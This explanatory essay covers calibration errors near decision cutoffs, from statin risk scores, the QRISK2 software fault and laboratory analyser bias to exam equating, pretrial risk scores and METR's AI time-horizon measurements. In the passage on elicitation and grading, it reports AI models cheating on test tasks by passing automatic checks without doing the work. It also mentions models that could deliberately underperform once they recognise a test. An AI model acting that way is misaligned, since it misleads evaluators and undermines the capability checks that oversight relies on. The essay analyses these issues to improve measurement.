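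Lowering the cutoff can bring the number of people eligible for a statin back to its old level, but how far to lower it depends on the population. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes 3% on PREVENT as roughly equivalent to 7.5% on the old equations. At Vanderbilt, however, a cutoff of 3% would have increased the number of eligible patients by 27.5%. In MESA, 68% of participants scored at least 3% and 50% scored at least 5%, so keeping the eligible share at its old level of 55% would have required a cutoff of about 4.5%.

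No single cutoff restores the previous number of statin-eligible patients in every group. At a 3% cutoff, eligibility at Vanderbilt would have risen by 32.7% among White patients and fallen by 4.7% among Black patients. It would have risen by 53.7% among women and 5.0% among men.

Spitz and colleagues removed one change at a time from the 2026 guideline and counted how many of the newly eligible people would no longer qualify. Without the 30-year risk criterion, 66.1% would no longer qualify. The figure was 14.8% for the inflammation test, 10.8% for the switch to PREVENT, 9.7% for the wider age range, 5.8% for the LDL rule and 0.2% for kidney disease. These percentages add up to more than 100% because some people need two changes to qualify. For example, a 35-year-old may need both the lower minimum age and the 30-year criterion.

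Most of the increase therefore comes from a decision to treat people earlier in life rather than from errors in the old ten-year scores. That decision also creates a cutoff of 10% for 30-year risk, which has its own calibration problem. Checking a 30-year prediction directly takes 30 years of follow-up, and treatments and habits are likely to change in that time.

### The QRISK2 software fault

A well-calibrated equation can still give wrong scores if the software supplies it with the wrong data. This happened in English general practice with QRISK2, which many doctors used through SystmOne, a patient record system made by TPP.

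According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some clinical codes were missing from the calculator, and TPP had wrongly matched some of QRISK2's diagnosis codes to those in SystmOne. In a letter from NHS England to general practices, *In full*, Geddes explains that the fault affected scores calculated from data that SystmOne had filled in automatically. Doctors got correct results if they cleared the form and entered the data by hand, or if they used the online version.

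The fault dated back to 2009, but TPP did not discover it until April 2016. The company estimated that the fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at 2,600 practices. Some scores were too high and others too low, so the errors would have partly cancelled out in the total number of patients above the cutoff. That may be one reason the fault went unnoticed for seven years.

NHS England was mainly concerned about scores that had fallen on the wrong side of a treatment cutoff. The statin cutoff was 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards. Practices were to start with untreated patients whose score had moved from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that called for a statin regardless of the score. They were then to turn to untreated patients who had moved from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, then to patients on statins whose new score was below 10%, and finally to patients with high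 blood pressure who were not taking drugs for it and whose score had moved above 20%.

For patients already on statins, a new score could not show whether the original prescription had been a mistake. Statins lower cholesterol, so a score below 10% might mean the patient had never needed the drug, or that the drug was working. Geddes's letter advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose whether to continue the statin or try stopping it.

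It is unclear how many patients crossed a cutoff because of the fault. TPP told Digital Health that only a "handful" would need to see their doctor again for this reason. But NHS England expected an average practice to review up to about 100 patients, or up to about 260,000 across 2,600 practices. Its four priority groups consisted mainly of people whose old and new scores were on opposite sides of a cutoff. If most of the 260,000 came from those groups, far more than a handful had crossed. Some would have crossed even without the fault, because TPP calculated the new scores from current records and the patients had grown older.

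The British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients to be low. NHS England's tests partly support this view, since they suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was relatively small. But because the harm grows with the square of the error, patients with the largest errors could still face serious consequences.

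## Laboratory limits, pass marks and public-sector risk scores

The QRISK2 fault raised some scores and lowered others, so its effects partly cancelled out in the totals. This doesn't happen with a badly calibrated laboratory analyser, because it shifts every patient's result in the same direction.

### One faulty batch, millions of calcium tests

High blood calcium usually comes from an overactive parathyroid gland or cancer. Its symptoms, such as tiredness and confusion, can have many other causes, so doctors depend heavily on the laboratory result. The normal range for adults is typically 8.9 to 10.1 mg per decilitre.

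Equipment makers produce calibrators, the reference solutions for laboratory analysers, in large batches. If a batch's label is 2% too high, every reading is 2% too high until the laboratory opens the next batch. The error is proportional to the reading, but it hardly varies across the narrow normal range, from 0.18 mg at the bottom to 0.20 mg at the top. Gallaher and colleagues, who estimated the cost of such errors for the US standards institute NIST in 2004, treat the bias as uniform.

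The narrow range also makes the bias matter more. An error of 0.5 mg is only about 5% of a normal reading, but over 40% of the width of the range. A laboratory manager told the researchers that calcium was the most problematic substance to measure, because healthy people differ so little. In terms of the density formula, many patients are close enough to the limit that a small error could move them across it.

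Gallaher and colleagues used the records of more than 89,000 adults who had a calcium test result of at least 8.9 mg at the Mayo Clinic in 1998 or 1999. They counted each patient's tests and procedures over the next 12 months. The table shows the counts for one common follow-up, a test for parathyroid hormone.

| First calcium reading, mg per decilitre | Patients | Hormone tests per patient |
|---|---|---|
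| 8.9–10.0 | 78,232 | 0.018 |
| 10.1 | 4,070 | 0.028 |
| 10.2 | 2,862 | 0.107 |
| 10.3 | 1,909 | 0.165 |
| 10.4 | 1,282 | 0.281 |
| 10.5 | 850 | 0.326 |
| 11.0 | 133 | 0.579 |

In the full data, 8,842 patients had a reading above 10.1. If every reading had been 0.1 mg higher, the 4,070 patients at 10.1 would have joined them, an increase of 46%.

Hormone tests per patient almost quadruple between readings of 10.1 and 10.2, so doctors do treat the limit as a cutoff. But testing keeps rising above the limit, because doctors also respond to how high the reading is. If readings were 0.1 mg higher, these rates would give about 890 more hormone tests, an increase of 24%. A little over a third of these would be for patients who newly cross the limit. The rest would be for patients already above it, so a count of crossings would miss most of the extra testing.

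Gallaher and colleagues estimated the cost of the bias from the 26 procedures that became more frequent as the first reading rose. They counted at most three of each per patient, so that a few very ill patients under constant monitoring would not distort the result, and multiplied the counts by Medicare and private insurance rates. This gave the average follow-up cost at each first reading. For privately insured patients, it rises from about $650 at 10.0 mg to $1,700 at 11.0 mg. They then shifted this cost curve by the bias. If an analyser reads 0.5 mg too high, a patient whose true value is 11.0 mg receives the follow-up of a patient at 11.5 mg, which costs about $700 more.

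Most patients are well inside the normal range, so the average increase is much smaller, at $16.90 per patient for a bias of 0.1 mg and $56 for a bias of 0.5 mg. About 23.7 million American adults had this kind of test each year. Gallaher and colleagues assumed the bias affected 15% of them, or 3.55 million people, which gives a national cost of $60 million to $199 million a year.

The 15% is a hypothetical figure for a scenario in which one large manufacturer ships a faulty batch that stays in use for up to a year. The three largest manufacturers each had between 21% and 28% of the hospital market, so a single fault could reach more than 15% of patients. The range of biases comes from interviews with four laboratory managers and four equipment makers.

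The two cost estimates are also hard to reconcile. There are more patients per 0.1 mg further below the limit, so a bias five times as large should cost more than five times as much, but the estimate is only 3.3 times as much. The cost curve also probably overstates the cost of a false alarm, because it describes patients whose readings were mostly right. A healthy patient with a false reading of 10.5 will often have a normal hormone test, and the doctor can stop there. A patient whose calcium really is 10.5 is more likely to go on to parathyroid surgery, which is one of the 26 procedures.

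However, the $199 million total covers only false alarms, not missed cases. Gallaher and colleagues left out patients with readings below 8.9 mg and warn that their model represents upward biases better than downward ones. If an analyser reads too low, some patients with parathyroid disease will go untreated and may develop kidney damage or fractures.

Data from a laboratory survey suggest that the range of biases was realistic. In *The Quality of Calcium Testing*, Westgard (2005) used results from about 5,000 laboratories that had measured the same samples, and found an average bias of 0.24 mg relative to the mean of all laboratories. This average doesn't support his conclusion that the national cost lies between $60 million and $199 million, because it doesn't distinguish laboratories that read high from those that read low. The NIST figures are based on the assumption that 15% of tests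 read high and the rest are correct.

Westgard also points out that American rules for proficiency tests allowed a total error of 1.0 mg, nearly the whole width of the normal range. A laboratory that reported 10.3 for a sample with a true value of 9.3 would have passed.

### A diabetes test that read too high

In 2024, a calibration fault of this kind affected HbA1c tests of English patients. HbA1c tests measure how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, which reflects average blood sugar over the preceding weeks. In Britain, a result of 48 mmol/mol or more indicates diabetes, and one from 42 to just under 48 indicates prediabetes.

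Some hospital laboratories used a Trinity Biotech analyser that gave falsely high results. The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reports that 16 hospital trusts used the machines and at least 55,000 people needed another blood test. Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests* reports that NHS England later named 18 trusts.

Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, traces the cause through the manufacturer's safety notices. One factor was carryover of blood from one sample to the next. Another was a shift in the calibrators. Every batch had met the manufacturer's specification, but earlier batches tended towards the lower limit of the permitted range and recent ones towards the upper limit. If a manufacturer accepts batches up to 2% too low or too high, a laboratory's results rise by about 4% when it switches from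 the lowest acceptable batch to the highest, even though both meet the specification.

The BBC reports that 55,000 people need another test. Freeman describes 50,000 to 55,000 people as misdiagnosed, but many of those who need another test presumably had the right diagnosis. The national total is a better guide to the number of false diagnoses. NHS England told the BBC that diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected, which implies that it had expected about 250,000. Fewer than 10% of its laboratories had the fault. If they handled a tenth of the country's tests, they would normally have accounted for about 25,000 diagnoses, so an extra 10,000 would be an increase of 40%. The 10,000 do not include people wrongly told that they had prediabetes.

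Diagnoses can rise because an instrument is wrong or because the population has become less healthy. The National Diabetes Audit therefore compares general practices that used an affected laboratory with a control group of other practices, month by month. Freeman reports that an earlier analysis of patient records found a spike around July and August 2024 in areas where laboratories used the Trinity Biotech analyser, but not in areas that used a competitor's.

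For individual patients, treatment can hide the mistake. The BBC interviewed a woman from Hull who was diagnosed with diabetes in October 2024 and later took the maximum dose of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. When a new test in April 2025 showed no diabetes, she assumed the drug had worked. She learned later that month that the first result might have been wrong. Doctors reviewing QRISK2 scores faced the same uncertainty with patients who were already taking statins.

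After the fault, Trinity Biotech agreed to add "aid to diagnosis" to the analyser's stated uses, alongside monitoring people with diabetes, according to the MHRA. A constant bias matters more in diagnosis than in monitoring. A doctor monitoring a patient looks for a change between two readings, and the bias cancels out in the difference. To diagnose diabetes, the doctor compares one reading with a fixed cutoff, so the full bias affects the result.

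Results from laboratories that meet every quality standard can still differ enough to change who is classified as having diabetes. In *Glycated haemoglobin measurements from UK Biobank are different*, Young, McDonald and Shields compared two HbA1c results for each of 1,039 people without diagnosed diabetes. One result came from UK Biobank, a large research study, and the other came from an NHS laboratory within 100 days of the first. The UK Biobank results were about 2 mmol/mol lower on average. According to the line fitted to the data, a UK Biobank result of 48 mmol/mol, the standard cutoff for diabetes, corresponds to an NHS result of 49.9. Researchers who apply that cutoff to UK Biobank data therefore find fewer people with diabetes than general practitioners would.

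The most likely cause of the gap is that UK Biobank kept its samples frozen for 4 to 10 years. The researchers also considered differences between analysers, but UK Biobank's analyser tends to read higher than most NHS models, which would have produced the opposite gap.

*Could continuous subcutaneous glucose sensors (CGMS) be repurposed to diagnose diabetes* (Whyte and Heald, 2025) reports that international standardisation has reduced the variation between laboratories from as much as 20% to about 3.5%, or roughly 2 mmol/mol at the diagnostic cutoff. The paper warns that even a small bias could still reclassify millions of people.

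### When the same reading means different things

A perfectly calibrated analyser can still give misleading results for some groups of people. Doctors use HbA1c to measure blood sugar, but it also depends on the patient's red blood cells. PHG Foundation's *Rethinking HbA1c* describes a study of 43,088 British Bangladeshi and Pakistani people, some of whom carried an inherited haemoglobin variant called HbE. Carriers had higher HbA1c than non-carriers with the same blood sugar, and more of them had been diagnosed with diabetes or prediabetes. Yet they had lower rates of diabetic eye disease and stroke-related disease, so the researchers suspect that the test overdiagnoses carriers.

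G6PD deficiency, the subject of *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, has the opposite effect. In people with this inherited enzyme shortage, red blood cells can die early and have less time to collect sugar. HbA1c is then too low, and a doctor may miss diabetes. The PHG Foundation estimates that prevention opportunities lost through missed prediabetes cost £970,000 to £1.39 million per 100,000 people over ten years.

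No single cutoff can correct both errors. Raising it would reduce overdiagnosis among people with HbE but miss even more people with G6PD deficiency, and lowering it would do the reverse. A laboratory's usual quality checks can't reveal either problem, because the analyser may be measuring HbA1c correctly. Doctors have to know which patients carry the variants and use a different test for them, such as a blood glucose test.

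### Pass marks and the difficulty of the paper

An examination board that sets a new paper every year also has a calibration problem. No two papers are equally hard, so scoring 60 marks may take more ability in one year than in the next. Equating is the statistical procedure that converts marks on a new paper into equivalent marks on an old one. If the pass mark is 60 and the new paper is 2 marks harder, a candidate who scores 58 should receive an equated score of 60 and pass.

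The board can't just compare the two years' average marks, because a lower average may mean a harder paper or weaker candidates. It can instead repeat some questions from the old paper in the new one. If this year's candidates do as well on those questions as last year's did, the two groups are probably about equally able, and any difference on the other questions comes from how hard the papers were. But if the repeated questions have leaked, the new candidates look more able than they are, and the board concludes that the rest of the paper was harder than it was. It then raises everyone's equated score, and too many people pass.

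An equating error affects every candidate in the same year equally. Even if it varies randomly from year to year, it is a bias within any one year, so averaging over more candidates does not remove it. The table shows the effect of equated scores being 2 marks too high on a paper where marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20.

| Correct pass rate | Pass rate with the error | Change in pass rate, percentage points | Change in number failing |
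|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | +1.0 | −19% |
| 80% | 82.7% | +2.7 | −13% |
| 50% | 54.0% | +4.0 | −8% |
| 20% | 22.9% | +2.9 | −4% |

Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would think that teaching had improved.

Real improvements are just as hard to compare. American states report the share of pupils who reach a score called "proficient". Suppose pupils at two schools all improve by 4 marks on this scale. The proficient share could rise from 50% to 57.9% at the first school and from 90% to 93.1% at the second. The first school's improvement looks more than twice as large because more of its pupils were just below the cutoff.

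The position of the cutoff can determine whether an equating error makes the gap between two groups seem to grow or shrink. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another pass. An error of 2 marks raises these shares to 82.7% and 54.0%, so the gap narrows from 30 points to 28.7. If the pass mark were higher, so that 50% and 20% passed, the same error would raise the shares to 54.0% and 22.9%, and the gap would widen to 31.1 points. The difference between the groups' average marks does not change, which makes it a safer measure of progress.

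Some error is unavoidable because marks are whole numbers. If equating puts the correct pass mark at 57.5, the board has to choose 57 or 58. Near the middle of the distribution, about 2% of candidates get each mark, so the choice decides the result for about 2,000 of every 100,000 candidates.

### Risk scores in courts and child welfare

Some courts use a risk score to help decide whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Some child-welfare agencies similarly score reports of suspected abuse or neglect to help decide which families to investigate.

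Public-sector risk scores can also drift. If an agency's fixed cutoff selects 5% of reports, and a change in record-keeping alone then raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations, the agency will investigate about 22% more families, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

A larger problem is a score that is accurate for one group but not for another. Suppose a court detains defendants with a predicted risk of at least 30%. The predictions are correct for group A, but people in group B with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of only 20%. A defendant with an actual risk of 25% would then be released if he belonged to group A but detained if he belonged to group B, even though detaining him does more harm than good by the court's own standard.

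An overall calibration check may not reveal this. If group B makes up a tenth of the defendants at a predicted risk of 30%, the overall actual risk at that score is 29%, so the score looks almost perfectly calibrated. The court could calibrate the score separately for each group, but judges would then treat two defendants with the same record differently because of their group, which the law may not allow.

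Checking each group separately is not enough if the recorded outcome is unreliable. A court wants to predict crimes but usually has data only on arrests. Suppose 20% of the defendants in both groups would commit a crime before trial, and the police catch half of the offenders in group A and three quarters in group B. The arrest rates are then 10% and 15%. A score that predicts arrests perfectly will rate group B as riskier, although the two groups offend equally often. With a cutoff of 12%, only group B's average score would cross.

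Perfect calibration in both groups does not make their error rates equal either. In the next example, the score is either low or high. In both groups, 10% of defendants with a low score and 40% of those with a high score later commit a crime, and the court detains everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high score | 20% | 50% |
| Share who would commit a crime | 16% | 25% |
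| Share detained among those who would not | 14% | 40% |
| Share released among those who would | 50% | 20% |

A high score means the same risk for everyone, but innocent members of group B are almost three times as likely to be in jail because more of them have characteristics associated with high risk. Recalibration cannot remove this difference, because the scores have no calibration error to correct. Someone who considers the difference unjust has to change the cutoff, the predictors or what happens to people who score above the cutoff.

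### What each field can check

| Score | Fixed reference | Repeat measurement | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood calcium | Serum with a certified calcium content | Another laboratory's analyser | Parathyroid disease |
| HbA1c | Samples sent to many laboratories | Another laboratory's analyser | Diabetic eye disease |
| Examination mark | Questions repeated from an old paper | A resit on a different paper | Success in later study |
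| Pretrial score | None | The same records give the same score | Missed hearings and new arrests |
| Child-welfare score | None | The same records give the same score | Later findings of abuse or neglect |

Laboratories have the best reference, since NIST sells human serum with a certified calcium content. But Gallaher and colleagues explain that an analyser may respond differently to a processed reference sample than to a patient's blood, even if both contain the same amount of calcium.

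Repeating a test on the same analyser reproduces the bias, so a second high result can seem to confirm a false alarm. Repeating it at a different laboratory is a more independent check. Many doctors may already repeat tests for this purpose. In a small set of insurance claims from Kansas, 51% of patients with several doctors had at least one repeated laboratory test, compared with 12% of those with one doctor. The patients with several doctors also saw doctors far more often, which explains part of the difference.

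A laboratory can also monitor its patients' average result. If HbA1c results have a standard deviation of 10 mmol/mol, the average of 1,000 results has a standard error of about 0.3, so a sudden bias of 2 would stand out. Freeman lists the failure to monitor typical patient results as one possible reason the English fault lasted so long. Detection alone would not have been enough, since laboratories' internal and external quality checks had picked up the bias between April and July 2024 but the manufacturer did not issue a new calibrator until November. Freeman notes that nobody had clear responsibility for stopping the tests.

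Courts and child-welfare agencies have to check their risk scores against later outcomes, and their own decisions hide some of these. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing or commit a crime in the community, so a court sees few outcomes above its cutoff. A child-welfare agency learns most about the families it investigates, and it may never learn of abuse in a family below the cutoff. Both need some decisions that go against the score. If judges release some defendants with high scores, those defendants' outcomes show whether the predicted risks were right, provided that the judges did not choose the safest ones.

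## Errors in AI capability scores and the date a cutoff is crossed

A court can check its risk scores by releasing some defendants who scored high. AI developers rarely have that option, because they test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems without human help, and the disasters they fear have mostly never happened. They also judge one model at a time, so they can't measure an error by how many cases it moves across the cutoff, as they could with thousands of patients. New models tend to be more capable than old ones, so a later model will probably reach a cutoff that today's model doesn't, and an error in the score mainly changes the date when the cutoff is crossed.

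### Why nobody can calibrate the risk

A capability score is a test result, such as the share of tasks solved, that stands for what an AI model can do. Suppose a developer decides to add stronger safeguards once a model can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. To calibrate that cutoff the way heart risk scores are calibrated, the developer would need a record of many models that scored around 40 hours and were released without the safeguards, with a count of the disasters that followed. No such record exists, so the developer has to judge how a 40-hour ability could lead to harm, without data to show whether 20 or 80 hours would have been a better cutoff.

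Testers can check whether the score reflects the model's ability, as a laboratory checks an analyser, but ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, while one more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may not always mean the same gain in ability. A cutoff doesn't need equal steps, because any dangerous level of ability corresponds to some score as long as higher scores always go with greater ability. But a model whose score is halfway to the cutoff may be much more or much less than halfway to the dangerous level of ability.

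### From tasks to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced one of the best-known capability scores, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AI models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

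Errors can enter at every step of METR's capability measurements. METR gives a model some tools, runs it several times on each of 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and grades every attempt as a pass or a fail. It also pays human experts to do many of the same tasks and times them. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the experts took.

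| Step | Possible error | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | Tasks are tidier than real work | Too long |
| Task suite | Tasks happen to suit or not suit a model | Either way |
| Elicitation | Poor tools or too few attempts | Too short |
| Grading | The check rejects correct solutions | Too short |
| Grading | Cheating goes unnoticed | Too long |
| Human times | Testers are slower than people who know the job | Too long |
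| Human times | Failed human attempts do not count | Too short |
| Curve | The slope is too shallow | Too long for strong models, too short for weak ones |

### The choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In January 2026, METR published the results of revising its task suite. It had removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, the grading had errors or a model could easily cheat. It had also added 73 tasks.

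On the new suite, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Random variation between runs and new testing software explain part of these changes, but METR attributes most of the rest to the change in tasks. Because the horizons of old models fell and those of recent models rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

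Even tasks within one company vary widely in difficulty for a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents doing the company's own research work had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Agents with these success rates would score 52% on a test split equally between the two kinds of work, and 36% if only a fifth of the tasks were monitoring. Differences between fields are larger. One of the time horizon's creators, writing for METR, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

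The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained and can be graded by a program, like the exercises developers use to train models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and objects that the human comparison relies on a small, biased sample. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That objection is strong against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work, but weaker against comparisons between models, because all of them face the same tasks and the errors partly cancel.

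### Elicitation and grading

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. When METR replaced its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both versions. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had significantly different success rates, so chance may explain the other differences. But no single correction would suit every model. Where a difference is real, the higher figure is the better guide to what the model can do, because poor elicitation can only make a model look less able.

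A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly will also score too low. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested GPT-5 was unlikely to have done this.

The same review found many cases of cheating, which can have the opposite effect. A model cheats when it passes the automatic check without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find these runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them.

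How cheating is scored can affect the result more than everything else in the test. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Counting cheated runs as failures gives the lowest possible success rate, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Neither is clearly right, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those runs out avoids this choice but removes the tasks on which the model was most likely to cheat, which may not be typical.

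Checks that reject correct solutions matter most when a cutoff requires high reliability. If 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect model succeeds only 98% of the time. This hardly affects the 50% horizon, but METR notes that it would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

Chance can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to succeed, but closer checks showed that their gains were random noise.

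### Human working times

Of the 31 tasks in METR's suite that take a person eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and researchers estimated the rest. According to METR, 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Measured times are not very precise either, since 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three.

Like random errors near a high cutoff, errors in estimated task times do not cancel out at the top of the scale. A task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with an overestimated time than a longer one with an underestimated time, so strong models get too much credit for the longest tasks. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

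The human testers also know less about each task than someone who does that work every day, so they take longer. This makes a model's horizon look longer than it would if it were measured against experienced employees' times.

Other choices shorten the horizon. METR averages only successful human attempts, so if two people each finish a task in five hours and a third gives up after ten, the listed time is five hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in human times as large as the typical difference between two testers would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3.

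The doubling time never changed by more than 10% in this reanalysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The error might differ between tasks if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

### The fitted curve

METR describes the success rate with a logistic curve:

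p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. This curve is shallow, so the predicted success rate falls only from 50% for a 12-hour task to 40% for a 24-hour task.

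Because the curve is shallow, small errors in the success rate become large errors in the horizon. If lenient grading raises the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 55% and shifts the rest of the curve by the same amount in logits, the estimated horizon becomes 40% longer. If the curve were twice as steep, the horizon would become only 18% longer.

Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalised steep slopes when fitting its curves, so all the curves came out slightly too shallow. A strong model has most of its results on tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds, so a curve that passes through those results but falls too slowly reaches 50% at too long a task length. A weak model has most of its results on tasks longer than its horizon, so a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at too short a task length. A wrong calibration slope has a similar effect.

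Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It had less effect on older models, and the penalty had tended to make the horizons of weak models too low. The mistake therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was, but 20% is only about a third of a doubling, and horizons doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Even with the corrected curve, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but real models sometimes do, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower. When METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

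Fitting other reasonable curves reduces recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR compared the curves by fitting each one without some of the tasks and checking how well it predicted the results on those tasks. A version with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

### Scores beyond the longest tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

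*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the same problem with another set of tasks, which test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and the usual curve no longer fit the data well.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

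The longer tasks raise the upper limit of the test, but the times people take to complete them are again estimates. Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

### From a wrong score to a wrong date

Suppose the true horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months. After t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/D), so it reaches a cutoff c when

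t = D × log₂(c / h₀)

If the test multiplies every true horizon by k, the measured horizon reaches the cutoff when k × h₀ × 2^(t/D) = c, which gives

t = D × log₂(c / h₀) − D × log₂(k)

The error therefore changes the crossing date by

D × log₂(k)

The measured crossing comes too early if k is above 1 and too late if k is below 1. The cutoff c does not appear in the result, so the shift is the same for a cutoff of 10 hours as for one of 1,000. For patients, by contrast, the effect of an error depends on how many are near the cutoff.

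The next table applies the formula to several pairs of scores. METR's estimates of D range from almost 7 months for the period since 2019 to about 3 months for the period since 2024.

| Scores compared | Ratio | Shift if D = 3 months | If D = 4 | If D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent model before and after a 20% correction | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 on the new and old suites | 1.55 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
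| GPT-5.6 Sol at 71 and 11.3 hours | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 270 and 11.3 hours | 23.9 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 32.1 |

The fault in the curve changed the estimated date of crossing the cutoff by about a month. How METR scored cheating changed it by 10 to 18 months, assuming a doubling time of 4 months.

When progress is faster, the same score error moves the crossing date by less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the figure. If progress doubled in speed, D would halve, and a score that was 25% too high would change the date by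 about three weeks instead of more than five. But the developer would also have half as long to prepare between one level of ability and the next.

Horizons jump when a company releases a new model, but the formula treats progress as smooth. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. If the estimate were 20% lower, at 9.6 hours, Opus 4.6 would still cross a cutoff of 8 hours, so the error would not change the crossing date. It would fall short of a cutoff of 10 hours, which would delay the crossing until the next model. The error therefore shifts the date by either zero or a whole gap between releases, and the formula gives roughly the average shift over many possible cutoffs.

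The error itself can also grow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, he puts the real time horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes, which makes the benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times too long. If horizons double every 4 months, a constant factor of 33 shifts the date a cutoff is crossed by 20 months. The exact size of the error is doubtful because the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from a different index of ability, not measured directly by METR.

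Naam argues that the gap is widening because real ability grows more slowly. Suppose a benchmark horizon and a real one both start at 10 hours, but the benchmark horizon doubles every 4 months and the real one every 6. The benchmark horizon then reaches 40 hours after 8 months, 4 months before the real one, and 160 hours after 16 months, 8 months before the real one.

How slowly task length really grew depends on the success rate used to measure it. Naam's claim concerns 80% success between June and October. But OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. At these lower success rates, the length of task agents could handle therefore more than doubled in seven months.

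### The probability that one model has crossed

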